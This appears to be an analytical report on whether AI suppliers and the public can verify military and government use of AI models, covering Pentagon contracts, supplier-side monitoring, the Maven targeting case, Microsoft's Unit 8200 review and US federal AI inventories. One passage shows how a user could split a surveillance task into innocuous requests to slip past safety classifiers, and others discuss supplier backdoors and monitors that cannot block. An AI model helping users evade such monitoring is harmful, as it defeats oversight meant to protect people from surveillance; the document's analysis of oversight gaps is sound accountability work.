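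After suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) Each contract was worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contracts' stated purposes, which range from logistics to "warfighting". These purposes are too broad to show what the models would be asked to do. Later versions of the contracts add items to the list of purchases, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

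One of the documents, dated 27 February, the day of the classified-network deal, amends OpenAI's contract. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. This supports OpenAI's public statement that its engineers would be involved. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might contain an audit right, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, which shows little because the government had yet to produce those companies' contracts for classified networks.

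The most disputed words come from another version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. It calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that turns down as few of the military's requests as possible. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. If the clause took effect, it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it keeps full control of its safeguards.

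*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) recounts The Intercept's attempt to find out whether the Pentagon had done so. The records request had covered only final, executed contracts, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. OpenAI's spokesperson called the document an early draft and said that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon now also says that the document was a draft. One of its officials suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released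 files and the real contract.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since offices do send out the wrong file and the company has said repeatedly that it won't remove key safeguards for national security work. But the lawyer's first answer and the lack of any draft marking count against it. The signed text would settle the question, though neither side appears to have published it.

The signed page of 6 February can't show which text the parties signed, because it identifies the contract by a version number, and a draft and a final text can carry the same number. The parties could have avoided this by printing a cryptographic hash of the full contract above their signatures. A judge who received two versions of P00003 could then compute the hash of each and see which one the parties had signed. The Intercept could not run the same test on its redacted copy, because blacking out even one line changes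 the hash.

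## What a supplier can see of its customer's use

Even when both sides agree on which contract they signed, the supplier has to find out whether its customer is following it. In some arrangements the customer's prompts pass through the supplier's computers, while in others the supplier knows only what has been publicly reported about the customer's work.

### Four ways to deliver a model

In a *supplier-run cloud*, the company that made the model also runs it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards for the commercial version of Claude, which can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. If the agency in the running example used this version, Anthropic might notice the second team's requests to summarise organisers' messages and could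 suspend the accounts.

In a *customer-controlled cloud*, the customer rents storage and computing power from a cloud company and decides what to run there. The cloud company can measure how much the customer uses and can close the account, but it may have promised not to look at the content. If a different company made the model, that company may see nothing of the customer's use.

In *resale*, a third company builds the model into its own product, and the model's maker learns only what the reseller and the customer agree to pass on. The supplier sees least when the customer runs a *local copy*. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that its reviews of customers' conduct do not cover such use.

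| Arrangement | Who holds prompts and logs | Who can run classifiers | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run cloud | The supplier, unless the contract requires deletion | The supplier | The supplier |
| Customer-controlled cloud | The customer, on the cloud company's machines | The customer, or the cloud company if the contract lets it read content | The cloud company |
| Resale | The reseller or the customer | Whichever of them runs the model | Usually the reseller; the model's maker can withhold new versions |
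| Local copy | The customer | The customer | Nobody outside, though the supplier can stop sending updates |

Real deployments mix these arrangements. The Pentagon obtained Claude through resellers, and the model ran on systems that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies controlled. Knowing that a model runs in the cloud therefore isn't enough to tell who can read the prompts.

### What Anthropic could see

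Anthropic's lawsuits made public an unusually detailed account of one military deployment. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

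Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. After delivery, Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone may use it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court, concludes that the company can influence the Pentagon's use of a model only before deployment.

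Anthropic's description of itself as powerless is probably accurate, although it had a strong motive to say so because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. The Pentagon was in a good position to contradict Anthropic but offered no evidence against its account, and by August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access. If the account is accurate, Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own two bans by watching the model.

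### Maven and the school in Minab

On 27 February, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to phase out Claude within six months. The next day, US forces attacked Iran with the help of Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Maven relied on Claude, among other AI tools, to propose targets, rank them by strategic value and suggest suitable weapons. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) collects press accounts that Claude was still the main AI tool at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign.

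On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty and other investigators concluded that it was probably an American-made Tomahawk. In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

It is unknown whether Claude had any part in selecting the school. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know either: "we don't know exactly how these models were used." He still said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and he thought the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

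The Next Web finds these statements difficult to reconcile. They are compatible if Amodei was relying on general knowledge of how the US military launches cruise missiles, since he could then reasonably believe, without knowing what Claude had contributed, that an officer approved the strike. But that belief would rest on an assumption about the Pentagon's procedures that Anthropic could not check.

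Officers may also approve targets with little scrutiny. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, warned that faster targeting could turn human decisions into a "rubber stamp". Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been working at once, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a target. An investigator would need records of who opened each target file, what they saw there and when they approved the target. Even a complete set of Claude's prompts might not contain this information.

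The Pentagon has since replaced Claude on Maven. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying this work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael also said that Maven's users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

### Could OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI claims a much better view of its military customer than Anthropic had. Its "deployment architecture", it says, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions. OpenAI doesn't set the claim out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

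1. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, so every request passes through OpenAI's "safety stack", the software checks around the model.
2. OpenAI runs and updates classifiers there, and they can recognise a forbidden use.
3. OpenAI employees with security clearances are "in the loop", so they can investigate a suspicious request and report what they find.
4. OpenAI can end the contract, and would be willing to do so over a breach.

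**Access to content.** OpenAI criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and Anthropic's court filings largely support the criticism. A supplier that runs its own checks could learn much more. But a classifier can run without the supplier receiving its results, as Claude Gov's unread risk scores show. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who operates the classified servers, whether the company receives the results, whether its staff may read the flagged prompts, or how long anyone keeps them. If the results stay on the Pentagon's network, a classifier could flag the same analyst every day without anyone at OpenAI's offices finding out.

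Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a press report that the California court describes. His opinion is weak evidence because he had just lost the Pentagon's business and nothing in the court's order indicates that he had seen the design.

A supplier may struggle to recognise a customer's purpose when the work is split into separate requests. An analyst who wants to identify the people behind a protest could have the model copy licence-plate numbers out of a parking report, ask it in another session to write a database query that joins two tables, and then match the plates to their owners in software that OpenAI doesn't run. He would never have to ask the model for names, and a classifier would label the two requests as transcription and programming. OpenAI could look for patterns across his whole account, but this would work less well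 if he divided the job among three colleagues.

OpenAI's limits also depend on facts that a prompt may not contain, such as whether someone is a "U.S. person" or whether Pentagon policy requires an officer's approval. A classifier might detect that the model had ranked targets, but it could not detect whether an officer then studied the ranking or ignored it.

False alarms would also take up a lot of cleared employees' time. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, but if the Pentagon sent a million permitted prompts a day and the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of them, reading each flagged prompt for two minutes would take about 42 people eight hours a day.

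**Freedom to report.** Cleared employees, unlike classifiers, can ask an analyst what a request is for, but they have a duty of secrecy. An engineer who discovered a classified breach could not describe it to a journalist, and could discuss it at OpenAI only with colleagues who had the right clearance and a need to know. She could report it to the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee, but the public might still hear nothing. So even if OpenAI can satisfy itself that its limits are being followed, outsiders would have to take its word for it.

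Asking questions can be risky too. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive raised Claude's use with a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. The court found no record of whether the concern was about reliability, legality, morality or something else, and the Pentagon didn't identify any attempt to stop the use. Amodei had also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. Michael nevertheless cited the questioning in his 2 March memorandum as one reason Anthropic had become a greater risk.

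The court's order doesn't name the operation. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* that Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about Claude's use in the January raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. It's unclear whether the two accounts concern the same conversation. In either case, the Pentagon treated a request for clarification as a sign of hostility, though it is the gentlest response to an ambiguous finding that Baker and colleagues recommend.

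OpenAI might be reluctant to end the contract even if it suspected misuse, and it says it doesn't expect to have to. Leaving would be expensive, and OpenAI might be unable to explain its suspicion in public. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, it lost an arrangement worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The threat to leave is also weaker than it was, because Michael now wants several companies' models available at once. If OpenAI withdrew, an analyst might switch to Grok.

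OpenAI may well be able to catch a blatant breach, such as an office explicitly asking for profiles of protesters. That ability would be useful, and Anthropic did not have it. But the published evidence doesn't show that OpenAI can verify how its customers use its systems, especially when users are trying to avoid detection.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025, Microsoft acted against a military customer after earlier finding no grounds to do so. Employees and press reports had raised concerns that Israel's military was using Microsoft's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter itself and also hired an outside firm. The reviews included interviews with dozens of employees, and in May 2025 Microsoft reported no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

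In an investigation published on 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy.

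Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had not opened the ministry's files during its review, which was still under way (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). It had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

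Business records can show that a customer is storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data are phone calls. Microsoft depended on the press for that information, and its records became useful once it knew what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

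A supplier's report of "no evidence" is therefore hard to rely on, since Microsoft issued one four months before it disabled the services. The second method would also have missed a smaller operation, because the messages of a few hundred organisers take up so little space that the agency's second team would hardly have affected the bill.

Microsoft enforced its terms by cutting off Unit 8200's access, but this may not have interrupted the surveillance either. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's Dutch servers soon after the first story, reportedly to Amazon's cloud.

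### Why a state might refuse to be watched

A defence ministry would have good reasons to refuse to let a supplier read every military prompt, identify its purpose and step in. Prompts about targets reveal which places the military is studying before it strikes them. A supplier that logs these prompts keeps a copy of those plans on computers that foreign spies will try to break into, where employees the ministry did not choose could read them. If the supplier can also change the model or its filters, it can alter what officers see in the middle of a battle, and a careless safety update could do as much damage as sabotage. The supplier might also suspend the service during an operation because its lawyers misunderstood a prompt.

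The Pentagon made a version of this argument against Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also said that, at one meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of their bans. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, feared Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software".

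Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer a stronger version that doesn't depend on bad intentions. They list five ways a supplier's ordinary commercial behaviour can shape military decisions. The supplier can build its own restrictions into the model, change the model through updates, or gain leverage because it could withdraw it. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model refused a request. Finally, officers who use one product for years may come to treat its limits as normal.

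Anthropic mainly replied that it could neither watch nor alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the danger that Michael described did not exist in that form. It also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. Judge Karen Henderson of the appeals court said at the hearing in May that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She later dissented, but the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued use a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling.

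These replies are stronger against Michael's argument than against Wei and Shu's. A supplier with no live access can still build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery, deliberately or by accident. The Pentagon tests each new version, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Every such model has this problem, though, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

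Concern about a supplier's access also doesn't explain the Pentagon's choice well. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which could not see or change anything after delivery, and made a deal with a company that says it runs and updates the checks around its model. The choice makes more sense if the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's terms, or to Anthropic itself. The California court concluded that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

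The same court had pointed out in March that the Pentagon could protect its chain of command if it stopped using Claude, but the switch was slow. In September, more than six months after the order, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He called relying on a single model a mistake. Wei and Shu would agree, since they want every commercial model to be replaceable.

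CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critique, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Suppliers facing that uncertainty may see little reason to demand a closer view of their customers' work.

The security objection is much stronger against a supplier's power to alter a system than against the power to read its records. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software layer around the model. This layer would log prompts, model versions, human interventions and the outcomes of actions. Nobody has tested their design in a military system, but such a log could help answer the questions about Minab that Amodei could not. But the design would protect the state from its supplier by removing the supplier's view, leaving the operator with all the evidence about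 its own conduct. If the state agreed, an inspector general or a cleared outside examiner could read a copy of the log without being able to change the model.

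## The United States inventory of federal AI uses

The US government requires most civilian agencies to publish a *use-case inventory* every year, which lists each of their AI uses as a separate entry. The agency in the running example would have to file one. Anyone can download these inventories, whereas contracts and logs are mostly secret. An entry is fairly good evidence that a system exists, because an agency has little reason to list a system it doesn't have. But auditors and journalists have repeatedly found that agencies leave systems out, so a missing entry is much weaker evidence that a system doesn't exist.

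### Who has to report

In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), which requires each agency to prepare an annual inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI uses, including planned ones. Congress wrote this requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, to require the inventories for five years, until about February 2028. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum that replaced a Biden-era one but kept the annual inventory.

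None of these rules require the Department of Defense to file an inventory, and the order and the memorandum also exempt the intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes military, intelligence and classified systems. The inventory therefore can't show what the Pentagon did with Claude or is doing with OpenAI's models.

Agencies also leave out basic and applied research, unless they mean to turn it into a tool for their own use. They may withhold an entry from the public version if the law protects the information, for example under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) forbids them to do so to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. OMB receives the full list and could check an agency's reasons for withholding an entry, but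 the public can't.

### What an entry contains

Agencies must list AI uses that are planned, on trial or in full operation, and keep ended uses on the list as "retired" for one more year. The form covers the problem the AI is meant to solve, the benefits the agency expects, what the system produces, who sold it and when it started operating. It also covers whether the system involves personal information and which demographic variables, if any, it uses.

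The inventory has no fields for how many staff use the system, how often they use it or how many people it affects. A tool that one analyst tried twice and a tool that screens every visa applicant each count as one use.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software once for the whole organisation. These include drafting documents, sorting emails, generating code and summarising long reports. This sensibly avoids thousands of identical entries about tasks such as taking meeting notes, but it makes the inventory least informative about general-purpose chatbots. According to Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, more than three quarters of the major agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025.

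In the running example, the fraud team's use needs its own entry if it counts as high-impact. The second team might tell itself that it is only summarising documents, which the agency already reports collectively. That would probably break the rules, but the agency's published list would look the same.

### When a use is high-impact

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, social media monitoring in law enforcement, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting fraud in government services.

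An agency that labels a system high-impact must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. It must also offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public. For a high-impact system in full operation, the inventory form includes questions about each of these safeguards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, though the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

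An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. The 2025 inventory contains 110 such decisions, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The usual reason is that the AI's output is not the principal basis for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave this reason for ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS argued that the tool produces only addresses in a standard format.

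An address may determine which homes officers visit, even though it doesn't decide whether anyone is deported. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. The Biden rules came closer to this test because they covered AI that "significantly" influenced an outcome. Under the current memorandum, an AI use can count as high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but an agency can nearly always argue that the human's judgment was the main basis. In the fraud inquiry, the agency would only need to point out that a caseworker reads the model's summary before stopping a benefit.

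Agencies kept most of their earlier risk labels under the new definition, though. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under the Biden rules, 175, or 85%, kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and gave eight other uses the label for the first time.

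### Why 3,611 is hard to interpret

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses. Brookings counts only 41 agencies that documented individual uses, perhaps because some of the 56 had none to list. The total overstates how much AI is in operation, because about 9% of the listed uses had already ended and, where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were still planned or on trial.

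Government Executive reports that the inventory has grown 105% since 2024, while Brookings and FedScoop put the growth at about 70%. They agree on the 2025 total but start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive starts from 1,757. Brookings reports that 351 uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, which implies a total of about 2,130. The 1,757 figure is probably an early count from before all the agencies had submitted their lists, so 70% is the better estimate.

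| Calculation | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive's base | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Base implied by Brookings | About 2,130 | 3,611 | About 70% |
| The same, without NASA | About 2,110 | 3,186 | About 51% |

The increase in inventory entries is a poor estimate of growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it had previously left out. That change in reporting produced more than a quarter of the government's new entries.

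The remaining 51% is not all new use either. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, and some of those uses may have begun earlier. The Department of Energy's list more than quadrupled to 340 uses. It had also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to a clearer definition of research, and then shrunk the next year. Asked whether the government was using more AI or reporting it better, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, said it was probably both and also named NASA as a factor.

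### What the tax agency left out

A reader of the public inventory can't tell how much is missing from it. Government auditors can find out more because they can compare the inventory with internal records and interview the officials responsible. GAO, the congressional audit office, did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory had 126 active uses. The IRS had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public would see fewer than half. This is allowed, but GAO also found uses missing from the internal list. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. Several others were tools that IRS criminal investigators use to gather online information for building cases.

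IRS officials left ID.me out of the inventory because they did not know it was using AI. The investigators knew about the reporting process but thought it didn't apply to tools they had bought from contractors. They also said they might have left some tools out to avoid revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested describing such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed list. The IRS may have missed other uses too, because it had not checked thousands of contract documents for signs of AI.

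The IRS listed some uses very late. It began work in November 2022 on a system to identify staff who might misuse its data, but did not list it until June 2025. The first inventory the IRS published, in August 2022, had ten uses. Another 43 had already begun by then but did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Part of the growth since then therefore comes from adding older uses.

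GAO also found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries did not state an expected benefit, and nearly a tenth did not state whether the use was active or what stage it had reached. More seriously, the IRS put three uses of one model in a single entry. It built the model to select tax returns for research audits, but two other units now use it to choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS argued that the three uses have a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because a taxpayer selected for research is in a different position from one suspected of noncompliance, and the newer uses may need safeguards that the research use did not.

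The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It began adding ID.me's uses, and the criminal investigators planned to submit seven more. But checking entries takes staff, and the IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after cutting the team that did them.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of DHS, use it. The public first learned of it in June 2025 from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked ICE emails.

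A copy of ICE's entry in the DHS inventory gives the app's start date as 20 May 2025. DHS updated its inventory that July but did not list the app until 28 January 2026, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported. The delay may not have broken any rule, because agencies have to publish only once a year and OMB encourages them to update their lists in between. But an annual list can leave the public unaware for many months of a system that agents use every day.

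In February 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including an ICE facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

When the Mobile Fortify entry did appear, it gave the first official confirmation that the technology came from the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* noted. It also showed that ICE had deployed a high-impact system before finishing its tests or its impact assessment, and that it had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a result. An agency would be unlikely to volunteer these facts in a press release, but because the form has fixed questions, ICE had to admit them, leave a visible gap or lie.

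The entry is less informative about how agents use the app. It describes a tool that compares biometric data with agency records to help agents verify identities. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used federal records to report that agents were drawing on the government's face images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. Both accounts can be accurate, because scanning a protester's face is also a way to verify an identity. The form covers the task but not how many scans agents make, where, or of whom.

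### Homeland Security's revision

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline for high-impact systems. It filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several changes that are hard to explain.

The first concerned an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews. The January inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed, but the July version gave its start date as June 2025. The January inventory therefore included the tool but was wrong about whether it was in use. An immigrant who suspected that software had mistranslated her answers could have checked the January list and wrongly ruled this out.

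ICE moved a licence-plate reader from deployed back to pilot status, although DHS gave September 2025 as the date it became operational. Pilots are exempt from most of the required safeguards, and ICE deleted all the fields that described the reader's safeguards. This removed little information, because every field had read "in-progress". But outsiders can't tell whether ICE reduced its use of the reader to the scale of a pilot or just changed the label.

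CBP reclassified an identity-checking app for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". DHS also removed a customer-service assistant called AskTSA without explanation. It may have concluded that it no longer had to list the assistant. Readers could spot these deletions only by comparing the new file with a copy of the old one, so archiving every version is worthwhile.

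Other changes improved the inventory. The revised entry for the translation tool named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and Bowman called it "what a good disclosure looks like". The Transportation Security Administration raised one of its screening tools to high-impact. DHS explained in writing why it had downgraded a visa database with facial recognition. It also disclosed that ICE had retired Hurricane Score, a system in use since 2019 that rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding from one to five. Few agencies revise their lists this thoroughly within the year, and DHS would have attracted less criticism if it had left its January file alone.

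Information about safeguards is also often missing outside DHS. Brookings found in April that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the information that OMB requires. When a field is blank, an outsider can't tell whether the agency skipped a test or only failed to report it, or whether the agency stopped using the system when the deadline passed.

### Estimating what is missing

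An outsider can estimate how complete an inventory is by checking it against an independent list. Suppose an agency's inventory has 200 entries. A researcher compiles a list of 40 AI uses at the agency from contracts, court filings and press reports, and finds 28 of them in the inventory. She estimates that the inventory covers 28/40, or 70%, of the agency's uses. If so, the agency has 200/0.7, or about 286, uses in total. About 86 would then be missing from the inventory, including the 12 on her list that she did not find there.

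Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The estimate is imprecise when the second catch is small. The researcher's list, which corresponds to the second catch, has only 40 uses, so a 95% confidence interval for the inventory's coverage runs from about 55% to 82%. That puts the total number of uses between about 245 and 365.

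The estimate is also reliable only if a use on the researcher's list is as likely to be in the inventory as any other use. This is not the case when an agency keeps some uses secret. Suppose the agency has another 100 uses that it hides from the inventory and that no journalist or court has discovered. The true total is then 386, and the inventory covers only 52% of it. The researcher would still find 28 of her 40 uses in the inventory and calculate 70%, because the hidden uses are on neither list. A larger list from the same sources would narrow her confidence interval but would not correct the overestimate.

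The estimate can also be too low, because journalists look for what agencies conceal, so a list based on leaks will contain an unusually high share of uses missing from the inventory. The result also depends on when the researcher checks. Mobile Fortify would have counted as missing in July 2025 and as present in January 2026, but press coverage may have prompted DHS to list it. The researcher should therefore use the last version of the inventory published before each use became public. She also has to match entries by hand, which is difficult when an agency puts three uses in one entry, as the IRS did, or changes a system's name without giving it a permanent identifier.

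Contract records are a better source than leaks in one respect, because nobody chose them for being scandalous. They would have revealed an omission from the inventory of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies. In January 2026, the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot". SBA (2026) announced in July that it was expanding this work to find fraud in pandemic loans. In September, the agency's inspector general reported that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Outsiders could also have found the omission by comparing the July press release with the inventory.

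SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, which includes fraud detection, supports that view. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to collect AI uses from across the agency. SBA had published its first inventory only in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order, and its officials told GAO (2026) that they could not determine why there had been none before.

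Contract records are incomplete too. They don't cover tools that an agency builds itself, and IRS procurement officials warned GAO that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. The second team in the running example didn't need a new contract, since it used accounts on a model that the agency had already bought. Its surveillance would be missing from both the contract records and the inventory, so checking the contracts would not change the researcher's estimate.

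### The next inventory

The count of high-impact uses may fall in the next inventory even if agencies don't change how they use AI. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Screening applicants is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so agencies that follow this advice will have to argue that the AI is not a principal basis for their hiring decisions.

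By early December 2026, OMB did not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory. It had issued the 2025 instructions by August 2025, but a 43-day government shutdown then delayed that inventory's publication from 2 December to 28 January 2026. The annual duty still applies, but the statute imposes it only until about February 2028. After that, it will rest on the executive order and the memorandum alone, both of which a president can withdraw without Congress's approval.

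## Public registers and notices required by law

A US agency pays no fine for leaving a system out of the federal inventory, and private companies don't have to file an inventory. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to register certain AI systems in a mostly public database, and authorities will be able to fine companies that don't comply. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada publish registers of government systems, and California surveys its state agencies every year. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models.

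| Regime | What triggers disclosure | Who declares | What the public sees | Main exemptions | Who checks or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selling or using a high-risk system | The supplier, and any public body that uses the system | Intended purpose, status, summaries of impact assessments | Military and national security; police and migration entries are secret | National authorities and the EU's AI Office, with fines |
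| UK recording standard | A tool that strongly influences decisions or deals with the public | Central government bodies | The tool's purpose and its role in decisions | Sensitive information | Government reviewers, without fines |
| Dutch register | A public body's choice to publish | Public bodies | Purpose, data and legal basis | Whatever a body leaves out | No fines; the Court of Audit has measured coverage |
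| Canadian register | Federal use of AI | Federal institutions | Purpose, developer and stage | Sensitive information | The Treasury Board, without fines |
| California's inventory | A system that helps make decisions with significant effects on people | State agencies | A yearly report on each declared system | Courts, the legislature, the University of California | The state technology department, without fines |
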